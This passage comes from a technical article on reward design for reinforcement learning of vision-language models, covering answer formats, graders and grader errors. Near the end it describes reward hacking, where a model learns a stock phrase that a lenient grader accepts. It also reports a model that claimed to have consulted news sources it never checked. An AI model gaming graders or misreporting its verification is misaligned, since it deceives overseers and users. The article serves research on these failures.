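A mismatch between reasoning and answer can also penalize good reasoning. In responses from Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO, Huang and colleagues found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, and the reverse in 2.5%. An exact letter check gives the 18.4% a reward of 0, which makes sound reasoning less likely. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency for four Qwen models on spatial, mathematical and puzzle tasks, where the answer was more often correct than the reasoning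 when the two disagreed. The mismatch persisted throughout GRPO training and often grew. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither pattern is a general rule, but in both cases the reward for the answer is also applied to reasoning that did not produce it.

### Yes/no questions

Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of binary questions because yes/no questions have the highest rate of lucky guesses. But the hallucination benchmarks POPE and HallusionBench consist of yes/no questions, so a model trained on the remaining data is first given that format during the test.

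Yes/no questions are also the simplest way to ask about something that is not there. "Is there a dog at the bus stop?" has a correct answer whether or not a dog is present. A free-form version such as "What is the dog doing?" assumes that there is a dog, so it can lead to the same errors as other false-premise questions. "How many dogs are at the bus stop?" is free-form and avoids that assumption, provided the training set contains enough cases where the answer is zero.

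### Several correct options

Some questions have more than one correct option, and the designer has to decide what an incomplete answer is worth. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, give a reward of 1 for the exact set, 0.2 for a non-empty part of it and 0 as soon as the response includes a wrong option. If A and C are correct:

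| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| A and C | 1 |
| A | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

Full marks are harder to guess when a question can have several correct options. Four options allow 15 non-empty combinations, so a random combination is exactly right 6.7% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess when only one option can be correct.

The partial credit slightly strengthens the incentive to leave out uncertain options. Suppose the model is certain about A and gives C a probability $q$ of also being correct. Answering "A and C" earns $q$ on average. Answering "A" earns 0.2 if C is also correct and 1 if it is not, which averages $1-0.8q$. Adding C therefore raises the expected reward only when $q$ is above about 0.56, compared with 0.5 without partial credit.

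In GRPO, the 0.2 reward for an incomplete answer can have the same effect as full credit, because the advantage calculation divides by the group's standard deviation. If two responses in a group of eight get 0.2 and the other six get 0, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the two had been fully correct. Until some response finds the complete set, the update reinforces incomplete answers as strongly as it would complete ones.

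### How options inflate scores

Liu and colleagues built ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), a procedure that turns multiple-choice questions into free-form ones. Before using it for training, they measured how much models gain from the options alone.

They added five plausible wrong options to each question in two benchmarks of free-form factual questions, SimpleQA for text and VisualSimpleQA for images. If a model guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, its new score would follow the formula above with $K$ = 6, so a free-form score of 40% would become 50%. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, consistently scored well above this level, which means they were getting information from the list of options.

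One of the text questions asks for the date of a South Dakota resolution against Governor Kristi Noem. Without options, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a wrong date in February 2021. With six dates to choose from, it picked the right one, February 24, 2022, and wrote that several news sources and the legislature's website confirmed it, though it had not consulted any of them. A correctness reward would reinforce the whole response, including the invented search.

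Next, Liu and colleagues replaced the right option with "None of the above", which then became the correct choice. They did this on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, and on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. Models often reasoned to the right concept, did not find it on the list and chose a wrong option anyway. In one response, the reasoning arrived at "forest" but the model chose "home". The analysis covers only questions that a model got right with the original options and wrong with the altered ones. On these questions, the rate of such mismatches between reasoning and answer rose from 18% to 50% after the change.

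In another case, the answer options changed how the model described a painting when asked about its technique. When "egg tempera" was an option, the model described a matte finish and delicate colours as typical of egg tempera. Without that option, it described the same painting's texture and detail as typical of oil paint. This is only one example, but the options caused a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word.

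Liu and colleagues also report that models often chose the letter that had been correct before the change. On MMMU, the rates ranged from 30.6% to 42.5%, but most MMMU questions have four options, so a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones would choose the old letter about a third of the time. The rates on MMLU-Pro, from 28.5% to 36.2%, are stronger evidence because its questions have up to ten options.

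Rewriting whole benchmarks into free form lowered every model's score. GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU. If it had guessed among four options on the questions it missed, its score would have risen from 59.5% to about 69.6%, so luck could explain roughly half of the gap. The rest would have to come from using the options in other ways, such as elimination, or from the rewritten questions being harder.

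### How ReVeL rewrites a question

Deleting the options is not enough. By the count of Liu and colleagues, only 44.1% of MMMU questions and 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro still have a single clear answer without them. The others refer to the list ("Which of the following..."), leave a sentence for the option to complete, ask for an opinion or have several valid answers. ReVeL therefore uses four types of rewriting:

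| Type | Example after rewriting | Reference answer | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric | Find a refrigeration cycle's efficiency coefficient and its power in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 | number matching |
| Keyword | What is the manufacturer of the vehicle in the picture? | BMW, BMW AG or Bayerische Motoren Werke | word matching |
| Open answer | What professional position did Goya hold when he created this work? | working as the court painter to the king of Spain | language model |
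| Per-option | Mark each of five statements about a car's behaviour as true or false | True, False, False, False, False | list matching |

The vehicle question shows how the procedure works. Its original options were Mercedes Benz, Ford, BMW, Hyundai and "This image doesn't feature the content".

1. A rule checks whether the answer is a number. It is not, so the question goes to a language model for classification.
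2. The language model asks whether one simple correct answer would remain without the options. It would, so the question becomes a keyword question.
3. A language model removes the options and lists the acceptable forms of the answer. The question itself can stay as it is, because it makes sense alone.
4. Another prompt checks the list. It adds missing variants, or rejects the question if the answer is too long or too vague for word matching.
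5. During training, a program compares the model's answer with the three accepted forms.

With the question rewritten in free form, the model can no longer eliminate Ford as an option or guess the letter C. But the rewriting also removed the fifth option, the only one that let the model say the image doesn't show what the question asks about.

The per-option type keeps the list of options, so it is only loosely free-form. Five true/false judgements have 32 possible combinations, so a random guess has a 3% chance of being correct. A model that assumes exactly one statement is true raises that chance to 20%. But on a harder version of MMMU, 63% to 86% of wrong answers, depending on the model, marked more than one statement as true (72% for GPT-5). Without competing options to compare, the models tended to agree with whatever statement they were given, much as LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly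 everything on POPE.

Rules can grade between about 70% and 96% of the rewritten questions, depending on the benchmark, and a language model grades the rest. Liu and colleagues compared this mixture with a language model grading alone on 600 responses from three models. The mixture judged 98.5% of them correctly and the language model 97.3%, a difference of about seven responses. More important for training, the mixture accepted 0.3% of wrong answers, compared with 2.0% for the language model. But on MMMU the language model was more accurate (97.3% against 96.0%), because the mixture rejected 6.8% of the right answers there. Rules fail when an answer can be written in too many ways. A range like "1.30 to 40.45" can contain a dash, a tilde, the word "between" or a typesetting command.

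### Training on each format

For the training comparison, Liu and colleagues used GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems. One model trained on the original multiple-choice questions and another on ReVeL's rewritten versions. Two more runs added ViRL's existing free-form questions to each set. The scores are averages over four benchmarks, each with options and in free form:

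| Training questions | Multiple-choice score | Free-form score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple-choice | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Multiple-choice and existing free-form | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten and existing free-form | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training on options raised the multiple-choice score by 4.1 points but lowered the free-form score by 3.8, a decline that multiple-choice testing alone would miss. Compared with training on options, training on the rewritten questions produced a multiple-choice score one point lower and a free-form score 9.3 points higher. The 3-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with a free-form score of 21.3 before training, 19.7 after training on options and 28.0 after training on rewritten questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing in ordinary free-form questions prevented the free-form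 loss but brought only a small gain.

These figures come from the main comparison in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, which uses the rewritten benchmarks. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives different free-form scores for the same models because it tested them on the questions that still make sense without the options. In that experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's free-form score on MMMU fell from 21.4 to 17.1 with option training, compared with a fall from 31.9 to 25.3 in the main comparison. On MMLU-Pro, its score barely changed in the earlier experiment (27.6 to 27.0) but fell from 39.0 to 32.4 in the main comparison.

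Some of the gain from rewriting may come from practice with the format. Both the rewritten training questions and the rewritten benchmarks require bare numbers in a given unit or lists of true/false values. On EMMA, a benchmark of physics and chemistry questions, half of the rewritten items require a true/false list. Training on rewritten questions raised the free-form score there from 10.2 to 17.1, while adding ordinary free-form questions to the multiple-choice ones raised it only to 10.4. Guo and colleagues' finding that models do best when training and test questions look alike is consistent with this explanation.

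### From accuracy to hallucination

These results all measure accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test their models on POPE, CHAIR or HallusionBench, so any conclusion about hallucination is an inference. A model describing a photograph must produce every noun itself, without a list of candidate objects, as it does for a free-form target. If training on options weakens that ability, descriptions could plausibly get worse.

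The results for individual benchmarks make this less convincing. Option training lowered the free-form score by 6.6 points on MMMU and by the same amount on MMLU-Pro, which has no images. On MME-RealWorld, the benchmark that depends most on seeing details in photographs, the score fell by only 0.8 points. Option training seems to have mainly harmed the ability to answer without a list of options, and to have harmed image perception much less. However, training on rewritten questions raised the MME-RealWorld score by 6.0 points, which is the best sign in the data that free-form targets help with visual content.

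Removing the options also does not force a model to look. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much of its accuracy a model keeps when it gets no image. For multiple-choice questions, they first subtract the score expected from chance:

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the average of $1/K$ over the questions. For free-form questions, $c$ is zero. Before the correction, Qwen2.5-VL-3B appeared to keep 83% of its accuracy without the image on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%, so most of the accuracy it appeared to keep on BLINK came from guessing.

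Free-form questions can also be answerable without the image, even though they offer no options to guess among. On ordinary free-form questions from ViRL39K, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Many of these questions evidently contain enough text to work out the answer. Others may have a common answer. A model that calls every umbrella black will be right about many umbrellas, and a free-form grader will reward it each time. Ye and colleagues avoided this by generating plots so that the same question has different answers for different images. Without the image, a model then earned the correctness reward in only 0.3% of attempts. Whether a question can be answered without the image may matter more for hallucination than whether it has options.

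### Turning open tasks into multiple-choice questions

Some tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, have no reference answer for a grader to match. Multiple-choice options can make correctness rewards possible for these tasks. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts from datasets that pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They showed the model both responses in random order and asked which was better. A program then only had to check whether the model had answered A or B.

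The model never writes a story in this exercise, yet its writing improved. The comparison was with reinforcement learning from a learned reward model, averaged over seven text benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following:

| Model | Learned reward model | Two-option questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| The same, with identical prompts for both methods | 33.85 | 35.60 | +1.75 |
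| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The gain was small for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the three models that does not write out its reasoning by default. The extra preference data alone do not explain the improvement, because the Qwen-14B reasoning model reached only 33.77 when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the same pairs with direct preference optimization.

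These results show that two options can provide a useful training signal even though lucky guesses are common, but not that options work better than free-form targets, because the tasks had no free-form target for comparison. The "correct" option is also only the one labeled as preferred in the dataset, and it can contain false statements.

Training on two-option questions alone made the models' responses very short, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a small set of ordinary prompts, scored by a learned reward model at a weight of 0.1. Short free-form targets can cause the same problem. When Sarch and colleagues left captions and instruction-following tasks out of their training data, their model answered everything tersely, and its score on those tasks fell from 64.8 to 26.8. A model like this could get a better CHAIR score just by mentioning fewer objects.

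### Choosing a format

Free-form targets are the better default for most visual facts. Colours, counts, names and the text on signs have short answers with few variants, so rules can grade them reliably. Multiple-choice options can also reveal a mistake. If a model counts seven chairs when there are six, and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, it can switch to 6 and get the reward without counting again. With a free-form target, the answer 7 gets a reward of 0.

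Multiple-choice options make more sense when the question depends on them or when no reliable grader exists for the free-form answer. Liu and colleagues kept the options for chemistry questions whose answers are molecular structures in a special notation, because they did not trust a language-model grader to recognize equivalent structures. They had the model mark each option as true or false.

If a developer keeps the options, the distractors deserve most of the effort. Guo and colleagues generate new ones, measure how often the model in training falls for each, and replace the weakest over seven rounds. This takes less than 10% of the total computing time. On medical text questions, they compared the method with training on the original options and with three ways of converting the questions to free form:

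| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options deleted | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Unsuitable questions removed, then options deleted | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| Improved distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 |

Four of the five test sets were multiple-choice, which favours training with options. On PubMedQA, the only one with short free-form answers, improved distractors gave the best result for Qwen2-7B (74.0, against 72.5 with the original options) and the worst for Llama-3.1-8B (77.6, against 77.8). Automatically generated distractors also need a check for equivalent meanings. Such a check found that 4.4% of 5,000 medical questions had at least one new "wrong" option that meant the same as the right one, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1.

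Multiple-choice questions can also serve as an early stage of training. When free-form questions are still so hard that most groups of sampled answers are entirely wrong, an easier format produces groups with both right and wrong answers. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B first on yes/no questions, then on multiple-choice questions and finally on free-form ones. Compared with reinforcement learning without these stages, training in stages raised accuracy from 78.8% to 82.8% in mathematics, from 88.3% to 90.6% in locating objects and from 62.9% to 66.8% in classifying them. The comparison does not separate the effects of the stages, so it does not show how much the multiple-choice stage contributed.

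## How free-form answers are graded

A free-form answer has no option letter to check, so the grader has to decide which of many possible wordings count as right. Suppose a bar chart shows how the people of a town travel to work. The question is "What percentage of commuters take the bus?" and the reference answer is 43. Four responses end with "43", "43.0", "about forty" and "between 40 and 50". The first two are right, the third is a rough estimate, and the fourth is true but gives a range instead of a single figure.

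The choice of grader changes what the model learns. Suppose the correct answer is 43, and in a group of eight responses, four give "43", two give "43.0" and two misread the bar as 48. A grader that compares characters rewards only the first four, so "43.0" gets the same advantage as the misreadings, −1.00. A grader that compares values rewards all six correct responses, which get an advantage of +0.58, while the misreadings get −1.73.

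The program has to find the final answer in a response before it can compare it with the correct one. *ARS-VLM* (2026), which presents a gradient-free training method, takes the last complete box in the response and gives a reward of 0 if there is none. A language model could find the answer instead, so that the model being trained wouldn't have to mark it. The GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University tried this, according to its report on two open vision-language models, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025). It worked for simple questions with a single number as the answer, but it often failed on more varied ones, especially when a response looped or ran very long, so the team went back to explicit markers.

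### Exact match and lists of synonyms

The simplest grader normalizes two strings and returns 1 if they are identical and 0 if not. *Infi-MMR* (Liu and colleagues) converts both strings to lowercase and removes extra spaces. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also standardizes punctuation when training a model to read text. Exact match rejects right answers in an unexpected form, such as "43.0" when the reference answer is "43". It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but careless normalization can make it do so. For example, deleting all punctuation turns "4.3" into "43".

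Grading against a list of synonyms, such as ReVeL's three accepted names for BMW, works the same way but gives a score of 1 if the answer matches any entry. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses lists that cover aliases, units, abbreviations and number formats. The grader still rejects correct answers that are missing from the list.

A wrong answer can earn the reward if it is on the list of accepted answers. In some datasets, several people answered each question, and they did not always agree. Sarch and colleagues discard questions with conflicting answers because a model could earn the full reward for any of them. In the example they give, the answers included "fish", "float" and "tow".

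### Numbers and tolerance

A numeric grader parses both answers as numbers or formulas and compares their values, so "43.0" matches a reference answer of 43. Many systems use Math-Verify, an open-source library that recognizes equivalent formulas. "About forty" fails if the parser cannot read number words, and even if parsed as 40, it would be 7% too low. "Between 40 and 50" could pass even though it is a range, because a parser that extracts the first number gets 40, which a grader with a 10% tolerance would accept.

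Suppose that a grader accepts an answer if it differs from the reference answer $a$ by no more than

$$\max(0.001,\ 0.001\,|a|)$$

If the reference answer is 43, a tolerance of 0.1% accepts anything from 42.957 to 43.043. That is enough for rounding errors but too strict for a bar without a printed value, which nobody can read that precisely. The same tolerance is too loose for years, because it accepts every year from 2013 to 2017 when the reference answer is 2015.

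Counts are a special case because they are whole numbers. Kuaishou rewards only the exact count. Tencent's *Youtu-VL* (2026) does the same for small counts but gives partial credit for large ones, based on the relative error. For a crowd of 43 people, all eight responses may be wrong, and exact match then produces no update. If the reward is 1 minus the relative error, a count of 42 gets 0.98 and a count of 60 gets 0.60, so the model can still learn which is better. But the model can also get 0.93 by guessing 40 without counting.

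### Boxes and transcribed text

Some questions ask where something is, and the model answers with the coordinates of a box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the reference box divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Sarch and colleagues use an IoU threshold of 0.5, with box coordinates that run from 0 to 1,000.

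One of the training questions asks for the surveillance cameras in an image, and one camera's box is 20 units wide and 20 high. If a predicted box is the same size but 7 units too far to the right, the two boxes overlap in 260 of the 540 square units they cover together, for an IoU of 0.48. The grader rejects the predicted box, although the error is only 0.7% of the image's width. For a box ten times as wide and high, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.93. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for small objects. It can also accept a box around the wrong object if two objects overlap, such as a rider and a motorcycle.

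When there are several objects, the grader first pairs predicted and reference boxes one to one so that they overlap as much as possible. In one of Kuaishou's tasks, the model must mark the differences between two images. Part of the reward is the sum of the IoUs divided by the number of predicted or reference boxes, whichever is larger. If there are two differences and the model marks both with an IoU of 0.8, this part is 0.8. If the model also marks two differences that don't exist, this part falls to 0.4. When the images show no real difference, the model gets a reward for an empty list and a penalty for any box, so inventing a difference directly lowers the reward, unlike inventing a dog in the written reasoning.

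For transcribed text, the GLM-V Team uses the edit distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

$$R = 1-\frac{d}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

Under a reward based on edit distance, answering "43.0" when the reference is "43" scores 1 − 2/4, or 0.5, because two of the four characters are extra. Partial credit suits long passages, where a perfect transcription is rare, but it treats all characters as equally important. Reading a price of 1,430 as 1,480 still scores 0.8. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that converts documents to text, notes that an edit distance over a whole page cannot show which cell of a table is wrong.

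### A model as grader

The most flexible grader is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the vision-language model's answer, then outputs a label or a score. In *SciDocBench* (2026), a benchmark and training set for scientific documents, Qwen3.6-27B labels each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, which gives rewards of 1, 0.2 and −1. Sarch and colleagues use Qwen3-32B to score open-ended answers from 1 to 10, then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1.

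A grader model can recognize without a list of accepted answers that "Bayerische Motoren Werke" means BMW. It would also accept "43.0" in the chart example. Whether it accepts "about forty" depends on its instructions and how strictly it follows them. It may even accept "between 40 and 50" because that is true, and the model being trained can learn to exploit such leniency.

| Grader, reference answer 43 | "43" | "43.0" | "about forty" | "between 40 and 50" |
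| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List (43, 43%, forty-three) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number within 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Language model | 1 | 1 | uncertain | uncertain |

Box overlap rejects everything because none of the answers is a box.

Model graders are also inconsistent. Sarch and colleagues sample the grader's output randomly, so the same answer can get a 7 one time and an 8 the next. GRPO magnifies this noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight equally good captions get seven 7s and one 8, the caption with the 8 has an advantage of +2.65. *SciDocBench* removes the random sampling by setting the grader's temperature to zero. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) gives the grader a fixed procedure instead of just asking whether two answers are equivalent.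 The grader has to identify the type of answer, extract the content, restate the reference answer as a full sentence and then compare the two using a method suited to that type.

### Choosing a grader for each task

No single row of the table is right for every question. The GLM-V Team points out that "43" and "43.0" are equal in a mathematics problem but not in text recognition. If a label reads "43" and the model transcribes "43.0", it has added two characters that are not in the image. The team therefore built separate graders for each domain:

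| Domain | How the grader decides |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics | numbers by value, with a tolerance; other answers by exact match or a language model |
| Physics, chemistry | as in mathematics, but a language model if the answer has units |
| Charts | numbers with a tolerance, except years; words by exact match, then a language model |
| Text recognition | edit distance |
| Long documents | a language model |
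| General visual questions | exact match, then a language model |
| Locations | share of boxes whose IoU exceeds a threshold |

For the commuter chart, "43" and "43.0" both pass. If the question is which means of transport is most common and the reference answer is "bus", then "the bus" fails the exact match and goes to the language model, which can accept it. The exception for years prevents the mistake in the 2015 example.

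The graders share functions for simple steps such as extracting the marked answer. The team found that one weak grader could ruin training in all domains, and it recommends testing each grader on the kinds of answers its domain produces. For *OCRia-1*, every part of the reward had to pass tests on constructed answers before training began.

### Vero's ten reward functions

Sarch and colleagues took the same approach for Vero and measured how much it helped. They send each question to one of ten functions according to the type of its answer:

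| Function | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Exact text | 1 for a match |
| List of accepted texts | 1 for any match |
| Multiple choice | 1 for the right letter |
| Number | 1 for an equal value, sometimes with a tolerance |
| Order of items | 1 for the exact order, much less for the right items in the wrong order |
| Action on a web page | share of the action's fields that are right |
| Boxes | overlap with the reference boxes |
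| Click | whether the point lies inside the reference box |
| Instructions | share of checkable constraints that the response meets |
| Open-ended answer | language model's score |

The result goes into the total reward as

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{long}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the correctness reward and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ the format reward. The last term is zero for most responses. Over the final 2,048 tokens before the length limit, it falls steadily from 0 to −1. A right, well-formed answer that ends 512 tokens into this zone gets 0.75, and one that ends at the limit gets 0. A short, well-formed wrong answer gets 0.2, so it scores better than a right answer that uses more than 80% of the zone.

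For comparison, Sarch and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with a single mathematical checker instead of the ten functions. The checker first compares the two answers as lowercase text. If they differ, Math-Verify parses both and checks whether they are equivalent.

| Benchmarks (number) | Before training | Single checker | Ten functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts and text in images (6) | 57.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
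| Science and mathematics (4) | 41.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| Space and action (5) | 55.1 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| Knowledge and recognition (4) | 49.4 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Locating, counting and searching (8) | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Captions and instructions (3) | 64.8 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Overall average (30) | 52.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 |

The ten functions score 5.4 points higher overall than the single mathematical checker, but about two thirds of this gap comes from the three benchmarks for captions and instructions. The checker gives nearly every caption a correctness reward of 0, however good it is, because a model will almost never reproduce a reference caption word for word. On the other 27 benchmarks, the average gap is about 2 points, and the single checker still improves on the untrained model by about 2.6.

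The remaining gap varies between tasks, in line with their answer formats. It is less than a point for charts, mathematics and spatial tasks, where most answers are numbers, letters or short strings. It is 3.4 points for knowledge questions, where the answer often has several acceptable names, and 4.0 points for locating and counting, where many answers are boxes or clicks.

### Rules and models in the reports of 2026

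Developers disagree about how much of the grading to leave to a language model. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA uses no language model to grade answers to image questions. Each question goes to one of four rule-based graders, for text, mathematics, option letters or clicks. For clicks, the reward falls smoothly as the distance from the target grows. A response with surplus boxes still earns part of the format reward, so that small formatting errors do not cancel the reward for a correct answer.

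StepFun takes the opposite view in its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). It uses rules to grade boxes and points, but uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, to grade general visual questions. StepFun considers the model more robust than string matching or mathematical parsing when formatting varies or reference answers contain errors, and says that using it made training more stable. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

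Most of the others combine rules with grading by a model. Kuaishou and *Youtu-VL* try rules first on mathematics and science and use a language model for answers the rules cannot handle. Tencent's *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a small model for reading documents, uses rules to grade the conversion of pages to text and a model to grade answers to general questions about them.

Rules and a language model can be combined in two ways, with different effects on errors. With a fallback, the language model grades every answer that fails the rules. This rescues right answers in an unusual form, but almost all wrong answers fail the rules too, so the language model could still accept them. With routing by question type, the language model doesn't grade answers to rule-graded questions, so it can't accept wrong ones. That probably explains why ReVeL's mixture, which used routing, accepted fewer wrong answers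 than a language model alone. For short visual facts, routing with a good list of synonyms therefore looks safer than a general fallback, though it would reject a few more right answers.

### Cleaning the questions and reference answers

Even a perfect grader gives bad rewards if the reference answer is wrong or the question has several right answers. Sarch and colleagues ran simple checks of size, image resolution and format on over 250 datasets, then looked at about 50 examples from each dataset that passed. They kept 59 datasets in which they found an error rate below 5% and the answers suited their graders.

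A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then checked the individual questions. It removed questions such as these:

- A pie chart has no percentages on it, but the reference answer for one slice is 20.76%.
- A microscope image shows chromosomes, and the question asks for the citizenship of "the subject of this image".
- A photograph shows a cemetery with gravestones, a tower and a statue, and the question asks when "the place" was created.

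In a second step, a text-only model sorted the reference answers by type, and rules converted them to a standard form, so "$327,000" became 327000 and "8/3" became 2.6667. Answers that the graders could not handle were dropped, including "AC = 4, BD = 4", "1.70 million" and "Isosceles triangle". "Isosceles triangle" is a valid answer, but exact match would reject too many equivalent wordings.

The benefits were mixed:

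| Benchmarks | No filtering | Questions filtered | Answers filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts and text in images | 60.0 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Science and mathematics | 45.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Space and action | 56.3 | 58.2 | – |
| Knowledge and recognition | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Locating, counting and searching | 54.7 | 54.1 | – |

Filtering questions raised scores on spatial tasks by 1.9 points but lowered them on science and mathematics by 1.8, and the average change over the five categories was close to zero. Filtering answers helped only with knowledge and recognition. Sarch and colleagues still used both steps wherever applicable because they judged that the largest gains outweighed the losses.

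This filtering removes questions about things that are absent from the image, so training includes few questions with false premises. Accuracy benchmarks may not show how this affects hallucination. NVIDIA added a small set of unanswerable or mismatched questions to teach the model to abstain.

StepFun has GPT-OSS-120B check every question four times and trains only on those where all four checks agree. This removes questions that the grader judges inconsistently, but not those on which it makes the same mistake every time.

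### Whether the grader sees the image

Many graders work without the image. Rules compare strings or coordinates, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B take only text. Sarch and colleagues tell their grader that the image "is not shown to you" and instruct it to treat the reference answer as the truth about visual content.

A text-only grader loses little by not having the image when it grades a short factual answer, because the reference answer contains everything it needs. However, it can't detect an error in the reference answer. Longer answers are a bigger problem. Suppose the reference caption is "A woman waits at a bus stop under a blue umbrella." One response adds a bench that is in the photograph, and another adds a dog that is not. The caption mentions neither, so the grader can only guess from what is plausible at a bus stop, which is the same reliance on language patterns that produces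 hallucinations.

The same limit applies to grading written reasoning. StepFun wants its grader to penalize right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. A text model used as a grader can find an algebra mistake, but it cannot tell that the model being graded misread an axis if the rest of the reasoning is consistent. *SciDocBench* avoids the issue by showing the grader only the final answer.

A grader that is given the image could check the claim about the dog. Kuaishou builds its general reward system on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model. But processing an image for each of the thousands of responses in a batch takes extra computation, and the grader can hallucinate too, as the reward model in LLaVA-RLHF did. If the grader tends to make the same errors as the model being trained, it may confirm objects that the model invented.

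*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) trains a grader to catch such mistakes. The grader is given the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and judges whether the proposed answer is correct. Its training examples are the base model's own answers for labelled images, so they include the plausible errors that this model tends to make. During later training on unlabelled images, the reward combines the grader's score with the share of responses that give the same answer. A correct answer that only a few responses give can still earn the highest reward.

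## How models exploit the grader of free-form answers

Every grader makes mistakes, and the damage depends on whether the model can trigger them by answering in a particular way. If a grader accepts one misread chart in ten, however the answer is worded, the model can't learn to get this undeserved reward more often. If the grader instead accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, training reinforces the phrase. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that whether a model can trigger the errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can trigger may stall training or make it collapse.

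### Random errors

Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $n$ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1-n$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. The difference is

$$(1-n)-f = 1-f-n$$

If $f$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, a difference of 0.7. When $f+n$ reaches 1, the difference is zero and the reward contains no information about correctness. Above 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

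GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the umbrella example, where a quarter of the answers are right, these error rates shrink the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers from 2.31 with a perfect grader to about 1.57. The model learns more slowly but in the same direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when $f+n$ was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

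In their theory, errors below that limit slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. But real training runs end after a limited time, so slower learning still lowers the accuracy they reach. With $f+n$ at 0.7, the models of Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Smaller error rates do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), also on programming tasks, raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best score only from 0.892 to 0.869. At 50%, it was 0.781. Tolerance varies between models, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment that reversed the rewards for some questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with none reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

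### A stock phrase that beats honest answers

Now suppose that the same grader accepts a certain stock phrase 60% of the time, whatever the question. If honest answers are right with probability $p$, they earn on average

$$p(1-n)+(1-p)f$$

With $f$ = 0.1 and $n$ = 0.2, this is $0.1+0.7p$:

| Honest answers that are right | Average reward for honest answers | Average reward for the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
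| 20% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 71% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

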